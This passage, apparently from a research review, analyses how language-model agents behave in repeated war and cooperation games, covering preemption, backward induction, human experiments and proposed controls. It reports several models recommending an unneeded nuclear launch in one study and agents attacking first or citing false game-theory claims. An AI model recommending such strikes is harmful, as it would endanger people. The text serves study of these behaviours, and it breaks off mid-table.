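Kundu and colleagues found that the agents treated their own payoff as important at every level of similarity and mostly showed no concern for the combined payoff. As similarity rose, more of the texts used an argument called superrationality, which holds that two agents who reason alike will reach the same decision and should choose with that in mind. At its peak, the argument appeared in 96 per cent of texts. The agents therefore seem to have cooperated largely because they expected to benefit from it themselves.

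This scheme would need new categories to work on Chupilkin's logs, because none of its 17 corresponds to preemption, backward induction or reciprocity. The closest are risk aversion, a focus on equilibrium and an assessment of trust. Kundu and colleagues also read some of the texts themselves, but they don't report how often human readers agreed with the judge.

Two models each coded the same 3,194 explanations for any mention of the remaining rounds and any theory about the opponent. Payne and Alloui-Cros report that the models' agreement was 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is high, but two models can agree because they make the same mistakes.

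Agreement with human coders is better evidence, but it may still not be enough. *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?* (2026) reports that language models reach fair to substantial agreement with human coders on standard tasks such as detecting hate speech. One concern raised in the paper is that a model reads its coding instructions and the text as a single sequence, so the text can affect how the model applies the instructions. For example, a generally warlike tone might sway a model judge looking for preemption.

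The best example for improving Chupilkin's analysis is an experiment on people. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 participants play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against GPT-5.2 or another person, in most cases with a chat beforehand or between rounds. Like Chupilkin, they sorted the messages with fixed rules, but they also checked the rules against independent human coding and compared each participant's announcements with their subsequent actions. People almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. Counting the promises and threats would not have revealed this difference.

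### How far the results reach

Chupilkin describes his contribution as mainly methodological. He does not treat the results as evidence about how states behave, because the agents' choices reflect their training data, design and instructions. He sees such experiments as useful for probing mechanisms and suggesting hypotheses, which researchers would then have to test by other means. His game also leaves out much that matters in real conflicts, including private information, shifts in power, alliances and domestic politics.

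The choice of models is another limitation. Chupilkin does not specify which version of Sonnet or Gemini he used, so nobody can repeat those games exactly from the paper alone. Stronger models have also come out since, and by November 2026 *Do Language Models Mix?* reported on GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Chupilkin's four models had war rates ranging from 0 to 95 per cent under identical baseline rules, so their results give little basis for predicting how their successors would play.

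## Preemption: attacking out of fear of attack

Many of the agents that attacked in Chupilkin's games wrote that they were protecting themselves. Such an attack is preemptive only if the agent expected the other side to attack soon and thought it better to strike first.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied nuclear strategy, explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how fear of attack can lead two sides that both want peace to fight. *The Value of Hope* (Chipman, 2017) retells one of his examples. A homeowner hears a noise at night, takes a gun downstairs and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather leave without firing. But whoever fires first is safer, so the homeowner must consider that the burglar may fire, and that the burglar may be thinking the same about him. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A small doubt on one side gives the other a reason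 to shoot, which makes the doubt more justified.

Preemption in this example depends on both an expectation of attack and an advantage in going first. If the homeowner could shoot back just as well after being shot at, waiting would not put him at a disadvantage. The prompt in Payne's first-strike scenario contains both conditions, with a warning of an imminent nuclear attack and a statement that the side that strikes first will probably survive. "Fear" here means a belief about what the other side will do, and a language model can act on such a belief whether or not it feels anything.

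Preventive war has a different cause. Levy, in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, attributes it to leaders who see their state losing power to a rising adversary and fear what will follow. The adversary may have no plan to attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from building a bomb in later years, not to head off an imminent attack. Nothing in Chupilkin's game makes either side weaker over time, so the agents have no preventive motive.

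Players can make the same move as a preemptor for other reasons. One who wants gain would attack even if the other side were certain to hold back. A cautious player, such as one who follows the maximin rule, may attack even without thinking the other side is likely to.

Preemptive wars seem to be rare. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth*, Dan Reiter (1995) found only three among the wars between states since 1816: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War of 1967. The First World War is a disputable case, because German leaders in 1914 wanted to fight before Russia grew stronger but insisted on letting Russia mobilise first. Reiter argued that leaders hold back because striking first would damage them politically. Chupilkin's agents often strike first and have no allies or voters to answer to, so their behaviour would match this record poorly even if fear caused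 every first strike.

### When fear should change the choice

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, attacking gives a higher payoff whatever the other side does, so a player who cares only about its own payoff attacks at any level of fear. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the expected advantage of attacking is 2 − *p*, where *p* is the probability that the other side attacks, so the advantage shrinks as fear grows.

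In a stag hunt with R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, attacking lowers an agent's payoff by 1 if the other side holds back and raises it by 2 if the other side attacks. If the other side attacks with probability *p*, the average gain from attacking is 3*p* − 1, which is positive only when *p* is greater than one third. An agent that attacks in this game either thinks the other side's chance of attacking is at least one third or is not maximising its average payoff.

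*Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems* (2025) gives an example of a model defecting to protect itself in one case and out of greed in another. Mixtral, an older model, played against opponents that defected at random with a set probability. It defected against opponents that mostly defected, which left both sides with 3 points, and also against opponents that mostly cooperated, which let it win 7 to 0.

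A model may also defect without any clear belief about its opponent. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), a model had to identify its opponent's strategy. It identified a random player only 26 per cent of the time but chose the best move against it 87 per cent of the time, because it already tended to defect when uncertain and constant defection is the best response to a random player. As mutual defections accumulated, the model also made an error Schelling would have recognised, increasingly mistaking its opponent for one that always defects, even when the opponent was only reciprocating.

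But Chupilkin's game is repeated, which weakens the objection that attacking is the better choice however much a player fears attack. Suppose payoffs add up across rounds, an attack ends the game, and the game continues with probability *d* after each peaceful round. Permanent mutual restraint then yields 3/(1 − *d*) on average, which exceeds the 5 from a surprise attack whenever *d* is above 0.4. Above that threshold, a player does best to hold back if the other player will too, but to attack if the other will attack. The repeated game therefore has the structure of a stag hunt, and fear of attack can change which choice is better.

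The table, calculated with the same payoffs, shows how likely an attack by the other side must be before attacking at once is the better choice. This threshold depends on how long the agent expects the game to last and when it expects the attack.

| Chance of another round | Danger in round 1 only | Same danger in every round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.75 | 88% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 96% | 46% |

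An agent that expects a long game needs strong grounds for fear to justify attacking first, especially if the danger will pass after the first round. Chupilkin did not tell his agents the chance of another round or the size of the payoffs, so there is no way to tell which row applies to them.

This reading of the game may explain the gap between GPT-5 and Sonnet. If GPT-5's agents chose independently, their war rate implies that each attacked about 78 per cent of the time. Attacking such an opponent is the better choice under most of the assumptions in the table, while restraint is better under all of them against a copy of Sonnet, which never attacked in the baseline. Each model's behaviour was therefore a reasonable response to its own copy, and different levels of trust could account for the whole gap. Fixed habits of attack or restraint, regardless of the opponent, could also account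 for it. Pairing GPT-5 with Sonnet and telling GPT-5 how rarely Sonnet attacks would help distinguish the two explanations. If GPT-5 attacks preemptively and expects a long enough game, it should then hold back.

Kundu and colleagues came close to such a test when they added a stag hunt to their experiments on similarity. When they told models that the other agent made decisions very differently, the models shifted from the cooperative choice towards the safe one. Claude reacted most strongly, cooperating less at any similarity score below 80 per cent than when it had no score, but even at zero similarity it cooperated at least half the time. Fear would predict the shift towards the safe choice, but a low similarity score isn't a stated probability of attack, and each model had to decide what the score implied. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026), a study of stag hunts with unreliable messages,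 likewise warns that theories with sharp thresholds do not establish that language models hold the corresponding beliefs.

Public data may allow a better comparison. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models play 38 games with moves labelled by neutral letters. One was the stag hunt above, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0. Another was a mild prisoner's dilemma with the 4 and the 3 swapped, which adds gain as a motive to attack and leaves the danger unchanged. Affonso's main coordination score pools the stag hunt with five other games, so it can't isolate the effect of the swap. Comparing each model's first move in the two games would come closer, though the models knew there would be ten rounds, which gave them other reasons to attack or hold back.

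### What a third agent changes

A third agent gives each of the others one more possible attacker to worry about. Wars become more common partly because, with more agents, it is more likely that at least one attacks. That does not explain why the share of Chupilkin's agents that attacked also rose, from 49 per cent with two agents to 62 per cent with three. If the agents chose independently, chance alone would produce a difference that large in only about one in 80 experiments.

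Attacks also rose in more models than the war rates suggest. Assuming again that agents chose independently, the war rates imply that Sonnet's agents went from never attacking to attacking about 11 per cent of the time, and GPT-5 Mini's from 50 to about 63 per cent. The remaining attackers must have been GPT-5 and Gemini agents, whose combined attack rate rose from about 74 to 87 per cent. The war rates for those two models were already near the maximum, so they could barely rise even when more agents attacked in each war.

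Fear would explain such a rise. Suppose an agent in the stag hunt above thinks each other agent has a 20 per cent chance of attacking. Facing one opponent, it should hold back, because 20 per cent is below the threshold of one third. With two opponents, the chance that at least one attacks is 36 per cent (1 − 0.8²), which is above the threshold, so it should attack. Simple greed would not explain the rise, because a surprise attack brings the best outcome only if everyone else holds back, and the chance of that falls from 80 to 64 per cent.

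This is the best evidence for preemption in Chupilkin's choice data, but there are other explanations. An agent that expects someone to end the game soon may attack out of greed, to collect the best payoff while it still can. The prompt's description of the worst outcome also changed along with the danger, so the wording may have affected the agents' choices. An experimenter could test both explanations by adding a third agent that can't attack. The game would still have three players and a similar prompt, but no extra danger, so an agent that attacks out of fear should attack no more often than it does in the two-player game.

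Outside the game, third parties can also make a first strike less attractive by punishing the attacker or helping a side that showed restraint. Neither can happen in Chupilkin's game, which ends as soon as anyone attacks. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, analyses a player that has found one potential enemy but can't be sure who else is nearby. In one example, the enemy is certain to keep attacking, and striking it first raises the player's expected survival from 1.91 to 2.63 time steps if nobody else intervenes. But striking first is justified under every possible belief about unseen parties only if the chance that one of them acts is at most 44.5 per cent. Over a horizon of 200 later steps, that limit falls to 3.9 per cent. Above the limit, restraint is better under at least one belief about the unseen parties, though not necessarily under all of them.

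### The preemptive strike game

Psychologists have a game that separates fear from other motives more directly. In *Preemptive strike* (Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi, 2013), each player's only incentive to attack was the threat posed by the other. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) describes the rules of the original experiment and repeats it with lower stakes.

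In the original experiment, two strangers each received 1,500 yen and sat at separate computers with a button on the screen. If neither pressed it within 60 seconds, both kept their money. Whoever pressed first paid 100 yen, cost the other player 1,000 yen and disabled the other's button. Pressing never earned a player money, but it protected them from a much larger loss. The instructions in the researchers' own version avoided words such as "attack", "defense" and "opponent".

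*Preemptive Striking in Individual and Group Conflict* (Mifune, Hizen and colleagues, 2016) likens the game to a stag hunt. If both players press, either may be faster, so the paper suggests valuing a double attack as the average of the payoffs for winning and losing the race. On that assumption, one can calculate how likely an attack must be for pressing to earn more on average than not pressing. The table compares this threshold with the share of people who pressed in four experiments that paired individuals.

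| Experiment | Neither presses | Presses first | Is hit | Pressing pays above | Share who pressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simunovic and colleagues, first experiment | 1,500 yen | 1,400 yen | 500 yen | 18% | 50% |
| Mifune and colleagues, 2016 | 500 yen | 400 yen | 100 yen | 40% | about 40% |
| Mifune and colleagues, 2017 | 1,000 yen | 900 yen | 500 yen | 33% | 19% |
| Halevy, reported by Chipman | $3 | $2.50 | $0.50 | 33% | 50% |

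The shares do not follow the thresholds closely, and the experiments differed in other ways too, including their participants. As with Schelling's burglar, the right choice depended on how frightened the other players were. Restraint maximises a player's benefit only if the other player is likely enough to hold back, though Simunovic's thesis, *The Preemptive Strike Game*, describes it as clearly the choice that does so. In the 2013 experiment, half the players pressed, so pressing was worth 1,175 yen on average and restraint 1,000. In 2017, only 19 per cent pressed, and restraint paid better.

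The 2013 study also included a control in which only one of the two players had a working button. That player had the same opportunity to harm the other but nothing to fear. Only 1 of 26 people pressed, compared with half of the 32 who played the ordinary game. If spite or a liking for attack had caused the pressing, people should have pressed in the control too.

Participants' self-reports support the same conclusion. In the 2017 study, those who pressed said they had worried more beforehand that their partner would be faster, averaging 5.47 out of 7, against 3.72 for the others. Only 5 of 176 participants said they would be more satisfied with a successful strike than with mutual restraint. Participants answered after playing, so some may have been rationalizing their choices, but the control doesn't rely on self-reports.

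In *War or Peace?*, Jing, Gries and colleagues (2017) had students in the United States, China and Japan each play the game against one player from each of the three countries. Those who expected more foreign players to press were more likely to press themselves. This could be projection, since people who want to attack may assume that others do too. The researchers therefore gave those who had pressed the option of switching to a blue button, which cost both players the same small amount and prevented the larger loss. Most switched, so fear explains most of the strikes. But some hostility remained, since 15 per cent of the Chinese students facing a Japanese player stayed with the harmful button, as did 24 per cent of the Japanese students facing a Chinese player.

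*A Study of the Triggers of Conflict and Emotional Reactions* (Caldara, McBride and colleagues, 2017) also compared harmless opponents with ones who could attack, and found a smaller difference. People could pay $1 to destroy up to $10 of a stranger's earnings. When the stranger could do nothing, 3 of 43 people destroyed some, and when both could destroy, 10 of 56 did. The difference is borderline and may be due to chance. Destroying the other person's money did not stop that person from doing the same, so people had reason to fear an attack but gained no advantage by striking first. By Schelling's account, there should be fewer attacks than in the button game, and there were. When people could keep what they took, 31 of 43 attacked, far more than attacked out of fear in either game.

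Feeling afraid may matter less than believing that one will be attacked. According to Chipman, the psychologist Nir Halevy induced different emotions in players before the game and found that 49 per cent of those made fearful attacked, about the same as the 50 per cent in the control group. Only hope made a clear difference, lowering the rate to 31 per cent. In other experiments, Halevy varied the risk of being attacked, and players attacked more often when it was higher. Song (2023), in *Preemptive Strikes or not*, reports that people in a group version of the game felt intense fear and hope when threatened but attacked no more or less often.

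Among people, facing a larger group doesn't necessarily cause more fear-driven attacks either. In the 2016 study, individuals facing a group of three attacked about as often as those facing another individual. Groups of three facing one person attacked about twice as often. Each group made a single decision, so this experiment isn't a human version of Chupilkin's third agent.

### The same control for language models

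As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the preemptive strike game or its control on language models. The closest is an experiment by Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*. Nine models advised a country with nuclear weapons, called Alpha, in the last round of a contest with a rival that had none and could not retaliate. In one scenario Alpha was already winning and would win whatever happened, so a nuclear launch was unnecessary. With English prompts, the launch rates over 30 runs per model were still very high for some models:

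| Model | Launched when already winning |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% |
| GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% |

Fear of a nuclear attack can't explain any of these launches. Sonnet justified one in cautious terms, writing that it "eliminates all uncertainty and secures victory with zero risk", even though its opponent posed almost no danger.

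Touchent's scenario is still not the true control, because the prompt said that Alpha's leaders expected a win and that launching guaranteed one without loss. The human players, by contrast, had to pay to attack and gained nothing by it. Touchent also found that Sonnet's launch rate in this scenario dropped from 40 per cent to zero when the prompt was in Japanese. No account based on fear or gain alone predicts this drop, because the strategic situation was the same.

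A proper control would be easy to build. The experimenter could use the stag hunt with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, give the moves neutral names and tell the agent how likely the other side is to attack. In the control condition, the other side would have no attack option, so restraint would bring a certain 4 and attack a certain 3. The possible motives then predict different choices:

| What drives the agent | Other side cannot attack | Attacks 10% of the time | Attacks 60% of the time |
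|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Holds back | Holds back | Attacks |
| Maximin caution | Holds back | Attacks | Attacks |
| Habit of attack, or wish to finish ahead | Attacks | Attacks | Attacks |
| Habit of restraint | Holds back | Holds back | Holds back |

The experimenter needs the 10 per cent condition as well as the control to separate preemption from caution, because an agent following either would hold back against a harmless opponent. Testing for greed requires another change, since an agent in this stag hunt gains nothing by attacking a side that holds back. Swapping the 4 and the 3 raises the payoff for attacking a harmless opponent from 3 to 4. An agent that holds back in the first version but attacks in the second is attacking for gain.

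Experiments of this kind are practical with language models. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) reports a similar one on cooperation, which varied the risk of a shared loss from zero to certainty and added two tests in which agents could not earn any money by contributing. For preemption, even 20 or 30 runs per condition would reveal a large effect. An agent that attacks 78 per cent of the time when the other side is dangerous, and almost never when it is harmless, must be responding to the threat. If it attacks about as often in both conditions, it isn't attacking out of fear, even if it often cites fear in its explanations.

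The explanations that agents write in the control would also be worth reading. If an agent attacks a harmless opponent and writes that it had to avoid being attacked, it would be repeating a familiar justification that is false in this game.

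## Backward induction: reasoning from a known last round

Backward induction is easiest to follow in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both sides know the number of rounds, play continues after an attack, and each side wants the highest total for itself.

No rounds follow round 10, so it is an ordinary single prisoner's dilemma, and both sides attack and get 1 point each. In round 9, both sides can work out that they will attack in round 10 whatever happens now. Restraint in round 9 therefore cannot lead to restraint later, and attacking scores more in the current round, so both attack. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to round 1. Each side finishes with 10 points, whereas ten rounds of mutual restraint would have given each 30.

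The argument works backward one round at a time. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) sets out the step in a short proof for a related game, in which one player can give up some of its own payoff to help another. If everyone will defect from the next round on, a player's present choice does not affect its payoffs in those rounds, so the player needs to compare only present payoffs.

In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), the economist Reinhard Selten showed how odd the conclusion can look. A chain has shops in 20 towns, and in each town in turn a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop. If the rival opens one, the chain can start a price war, which hurts both, or share the market. In the last town the chain has no later rival to deter, so it shares. A price war in town 19 can't change that, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so the chain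 never fights and all 20 rivals enter. Selten accepted the logic but wrote that in the chain's place he would still fight the early rivals.

Robert Rosenthal's centipede game (1981) has the same structure with alternating moves. In a four-move version, the first player can take 4 and leave 1 for the other, or pass. Each pass doubles both shares and gives the other player the choice. A player who passes gets less than by taking if the other player takes next, for example 2 instead of 4 at the first move. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) gives this as the general condition for such games. Taking is also better at the last move, so by backward induction the first player should take the 4, although the same player could have taken 16 after two passes.

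In the best-known reply, David Kreps and three co-authors (1982) showed that slight doubt about the other player can sustain cooperation for a while, even when both players know which round is last. A simplified version of the ten-round game shows how little doubt is needed. Suppose the other side is one of two types. The first attacks in every round, and the second holds back until it is attacked and then always attacks. A player who holds back until round 10 and then attacks, or switches to attack earlier if the other side does, earns 9 against the first type and 32 against the second. A player who always attacks earns 10 and 14. Holding back is therefore better if the chance of meeting the second type is above one in 19, or about 5 per cent. A selfish player who understands this also has a reason to hold back, because an early attack would reveal that it is selfish.

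Backward induction is therefore the best guide to action only for players who are nearly certain that the other side will follow it too.

### When an attack ends the game

In Chupilkin's game, the first attack ends play, so the present choice determines whether there are any later rounds. Players therefore cannot ignore the future when they reason backward from the last round, and the result depends on the size of the payoffs.

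Suppose payoffs add up across rounds and neither side receives anything after a war. If the game reaches round 10, both sides attack and each get P. In round 9, an agent whose opponent holds back can attack and get T, or hold back and get R now and P in the next round. Attacking is better only if T is greater than R plus P.

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, attacking in round 9 brings 5 against an opponent who holds back, while restraint brings 4. Attacking is also better against an attacker, so both sides attack. Round 9 is then worth 1 to each side, as round 10 was, so the same reasoning leads both sides to attack in every earlier round, back to round 1.

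With payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0, the ranking of the outcomes is the same, but attacking in round 9 when the other player holds back brings 5, while holding back too brings 6. Each player's best response is now to match the other, as in a stag hunt. Peace until round 10 is an equilibrium and gives each side 38 points, but a first attack in any earlier round is also an equilibrium, provided both sides expect it. Knowing which round is last therefore no longer determines what a player should do. A player who thinks the other will either attack at once or keep the peace until round 10 should hold back in round 1 unless the chance of an immediate attack is above 94 per cent.

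Other rules give other answers. The table compares the two choices in round 9 against a side that holds back.

| Rule | T, R, P, S | Attack | Restraint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs add up, nothing after a war | 5, 3, 1, 0 | 5 | 4 | Unravels to round 1 |
| Payoffs add up, nothing after a war | 5, 4, 2, 0 | 5 | 6 | Peace until round 10 is possible |
| Payoffs add up, both sides get P in each round after a war | 5, 4, 2, 0 | 7 | 6 | Unravels to round 1 |
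| Only the final outcome counts | 5, 4, 2, 0 | 5 | 2 | Unravels to round 1 |

Chupilkin's prompt leaves the rule open. Gemini still reasoned back from round 10 to round 1 and concluded that attack was the unique subgame-perfect strategy, meaning the only plan that is best at every point the game could reach. This conclusion is correct for three rows of the table and wrong for the other, so it depends on an assumption that Gemini did not state in the passage Chupilkin quotes.

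GPT-5's output included the stronger claim that "by backward induction ATTACK weakly dominates in every period". A choice weakly dominates if it is never worse than the alternatives and sometimes better. The claim is false when payoffs are summed across rounds, even with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against a side that never attacks, attacking in round 1 earns 5, while holding back for nine rounds and attacking in round 10 earns 32.

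If only the final outcome counts, however, GPT-5's claim is true. An immediate attack then gets the best possible result against a side that holds back and avoids the worst against one that attacks. This holds whether or not anyone knows which round is last, so GPT-5 would not have needed backward induction. It could also help explain why GPT-5 attacked so often in the baseline, where the last round was unknown. In the baseline, Sonnet wrote about a stream of future payoffs, which makes sense only if payoffs accumulate across rounds. The two models may therefore have interpreted the same prompt as describing different games.

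### A test that separates calculation from recitation

Language models' training text must contain many statements of the textbook conclusion that cooperation unravels when both sides know which round is last, so a model could repeat it without reasoning through the game. Researchers can detect this by changing the game so that the familiar conclusion is wrong, as in Bin Tareaf's changed ultimatum game.

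A two-round game is enough to test whether an agent calculates or recites a rule. The experimenter gives the moves neutral names, states the payoffs in numbers, and explains that payoffs add up across rounds and that an attack ends the game. The experimenter also tells the agent that the other side is a program that will hold back in round 1 and attack in round 2. Fixing the other side's moves removes the problem of several equilibria, and the agent's first choice is then the same as the choice in round 9 above. An agent that calculates will attack in round 1 when the payoffs are 5, 3, 1, 0 and hold back when they are 5, 4, 2, 0, whereas an agent that recites "known end, therefore attack" will attack in both cases.

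Changing one payoff in small steps gives a more precise result. With T at 5 and P at 1, the agent should switch from attack to restraint as R rises past 4. With P at 2, it should switch as R rises past 3. The second series is especially useful because a common rule of thumb predicts the opposite effect of raising P. In Jervis's account, a higher payoff for mutual attack makes cooperation less likely. In this game, it makes restraint in round 1 more attractive, because an agent collects that payoff in round 2 only if it has kept the game going. As P rises, an agent that relies on the rule of thumb should therefore attack more, while one that reasons backward from round 2 should attack less.

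This test doesn't require the agent to look more than one round ahead or to work out what the other side will do. The four-move centipede game can test both abilities. If everyone passes in the version above, the first player gets 64 and the second gets 16. The second player does better by taking 32 at the last move, which is why the first player should take the 4 at the start. Changing only the 16 to 40 reverses the correct first move, because the second player should then pass at the last move, and so both players should pass at every earlier move too.

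| What drives the agent | First move in the original game | First move with 40 in place of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation from the last move | Takes | Passes |
| Recitation of the textbook answer | Takes | Takes |
| General willingness to cooperate | Passes | Passes |

As Kreps and his colleagues would predict, an agent might still pass in the original game because it doubts that the other player will work out its best move. The experimenter can reduce that doubt by telling the agent that the other player is a program that always chooses the highest payoff for itself.

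When an agent takes or attacks at the start, play never reaches the later moves, so the experimenter does not learn what the agent would have done there. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes a method for six-move centipede games that measures the model's probabilities of choosing "take" and "pass" at every move. Multiplying these gives the chance that the game ends at a given move. For example, the chance that it ends at the second move is the probability of passing at the first times the probability of taking at the second. The probabilities at the last two moves would be the most informative for a recitation test, because backward induction has to begin there. The method requires access to the model's token probabilities.

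### What the timing of the wars adds

War broke out in all 80 of Chupilkin's games with a known end, up from 52 of 80 in the baseline. Under the rules that make the game unravel, full backward induction predicts war in round 1, but first-round wars rose only from 51 to 60. The rest of the increase, 19 of the 28 additional wars, came in later rounds.

Chupilkin interprets the timing as early unravelling, in which conflict starts sooner because the agents know when the game will end. That fits the games that began with an attack, but most of those would probably have begun with one anyway, since 51 games did so when the agents did not know when the game would end.

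By contrast, in the 18 games that broke down between rounds 3 and 9, the first attack came in round 8 on average. This follows from Chupilkin's reported average of 1.7 peaceful rounds before war, or 136 over 80 games. Two wars that began in rounds 2 and 10 account for 10 of these, which leaves 126 for the 18 games, or seven each. The agents in these 18 games seem to have kept the peace for most of the game and tried to strike shortly before the other side would.

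Chupilkin does not report when each model went to war. The totals would fit exactly if GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini went to war in round 1 in all of their 60 games and Sonnet did so later in all of its 20. If so, Sonnet, whose war rate changed most, was the only model that did not apply backward induction all the way to round 1.

An attack in round 8 has several possible explanations. The agent may have reasoned back only two or three steps. It may have reasoned all the way back but doubted that the other side would do the same, which is the situation Kreps and his co-authors described. Or it may have assumed payoffs like 5, 4, 2 and 0, under which peace can end in any round.

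The agents' written reasons could help to choose between these explanations, but the published share of entries labelled as backward induction, 27.3 per cent, combines all rounds and moves. An agent that reasons back to round 1 and attacks in that round has acted on its argument, while one that writes the same argument in round 1 and then holds back for six rounds has not. An agent that first mentions the last round in round 8 was probably only counting down. A table of labels by move and round would separate these three cases.

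### How people respond to a known last round

People rarely follow backward induction when they first play a game that calls for it. In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had pairs of people play for a growing pile of money. Every standard equilibrium concept predicts that the first player takes the larger share at once, but the players did not behave that way. In *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), a replication with ten rounds in each treatment, play moved towards the prediction somewhat faster than in the original.

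EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, gives two explanations for passing. Players may think some of the others are altruists, which gives selfish players a reason to pass as well. They may also pass in error, which includes experimenting and pressing the wrong key. A player who understands backward induction could still pass for the first reason, so passing is weak evidence that a player can't reason backwards.

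*Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Eric Johnson, Colin Camerer and two co-authors, 2002) examined people's reasoning more directly by tracking what information they looked at. Two people bargained over a sum that shrank from $5 to $2.50 and then to $1.25 if they rejected each other's offers. Boxes on a screen hid the three amounts, and the computer recorded which boxes each person opened, in what order and for how long. Someone reasoning backwards has to begin with the $1.25. Most people looked first and longest at the $5, and some never opened the later boxes. People quickly learned backward induction when the researchers taught it to them, and they then searched in the opposite direction and made offers close to the equilibrium.

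A prompt normally gives a language model all the payoffs at once, so its output contains no record like this. An experimenter could create one by making the agent request each round's payoffs separately. The order of the requests would be behaviour that does not depend on the agent's account of its own reasoning.

People play the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma differently as they gain experience, but earlier researchers disagreed about how. Some found that the first defection came earlier with practice, as backward induction suggests, and others found that it came later. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) reanalysed the choices of 340 people from five earlier experiments and ran a new one. In all six experiments, people played the whole repeated game many times with different partners.

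Embrey and colleagues explain the disagreement by two opposing effects of learning. Beginners often switch between cooperation and defection. With practice, they learn to cooperate until a certain round, as long as the other side does, and to defect from then on. This removes many early defections, but the round at which they stop cooperating also gradually moves earlier as they play more games. The combined effect depends on the payoffs and the number of rounds. Cooperation can unravel very slowly, and in simulations some of it remained after a great deal of practice.

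Embrey and colleagues also found that people cooperate more in longer games. This could be because reasoning back through ten rounds is harder than through two, or because a longer game makes cooperation worth more. In a new experiment, they compared a shorter and a longer game with payoffs chosen so that cooperation had the same value in both. First-round cooperation was about the same. The number of steps seems to have mattered less than the payoffs, which is another reason to give agents numerical payoffs.

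In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked human players what they expected the other side to do. The players' expectations were generally accurate, and they expected play to unfold differently in games with a fixed end than in games that might always go on for another round.

The wars that Chupilkin's agents started around round 8 resemble the behaviour of practised human players, who cooperate up to a point and then stop. But the agents cannot have learned this from earlier games, because each game began with an empty history. The pattern must have come from the model or the prompt.

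### Models and the length of the game

The simplest way to study the effect of a known end is to compare it with an uncertain one. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six models the instructions from an earlier experiment with people. Some games lasted a fixed one, two or four rounds. In the others, players knew the chance of another round, which was set so that these games lasted as long on average as the fixed ones. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices.

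| Stated length | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| One round | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| No chance of another round | 9.2 | 33.3 |
| Two rounds | 10.1 | 21.4 |
| 50% chance of another round | 27.4 | 38.4 |
| Four rounds | 21.4 | 24.0 |
| 75% chance of another round | 37.6 | 37.8 |

The first two rows describe the same game, since a game with no chance of another round lasts one round. People cooperated at similar rates under both descriptions, while the models cooperated twice as often under the second. Most of the gap comes from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose cooperation rate rose from 37.5 to 100 per cent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate rose from 25 to 62.5 per cent. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, both trained to reason before answering, cooperated 3 per cent of the time or less under either description. Zheng and colleagues suggest that wording about the future may trigger cooperation in some models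 even when no further round will be played.

With the payoffs in this experiment, the threat of permanent retaliation can sustain cooperation only if the chance of another round is at least 54 per cent. Theory therefore predicts more cooperation at 75 per cent than at 50. People's cooperation was 10 points higher at 75 per cent, but the models cooperated no more often than at 50 (last and third-last rows).

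A model can reason explicitly about a game's length and still miscalculate it. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe a match in which each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last. Gemini calculated an expected length of four rounds and decided to cooperate for the sake of the long run. The correct figure is 1.33 rounds; four would have been right if the chance of continuing had been 75 per cent. With the payoffs Gemini cited, cooperating with a partner who retaliates permanently is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least one half. Here it was one quarter, so cooperation made sense only under Gemini's mistaken estimate. This is consistent with the calculation having influenced the choice, but a model that already favoured cooperation could have produced the same text.

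*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) offers the clearest evidence for recall rather than calculation. Four agents each received 20 tokens per round and decided how many to put into a common pool. Each token contributed returned 0.4 to every agent, so a selfish player would contribute nothing. The largest model, which had 32 billion parameters and was trained to follow instructions, contributed between 1.8 and 3.3 tokens more when the game had an indefinite length than when it had a fixed one. But when Teo told it that it was in the last round, it still contributed its usual amount at all but one of the randomness settings tested. Smaller models did not respond to the game's length.

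Teo concludes that the model recalls a response to the type of game and does not work out what its position in the game implies. Generosity could explain why the model did not defect in the last round, but generosity alone does not explain why it gave less throughout a game of fixed length. Together, the two results support Teo's reading, at least for this model. All the models in the study belong to one older family, Qwen2.5, and Teo accepts that larger models may do better.

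Some clearly do respond to the last round. Affonso told models that a game would last ten rounds and reminded them which round they were in. These are the percentages of cooperative choices, pooled over several kinds of cooperation game:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 8 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
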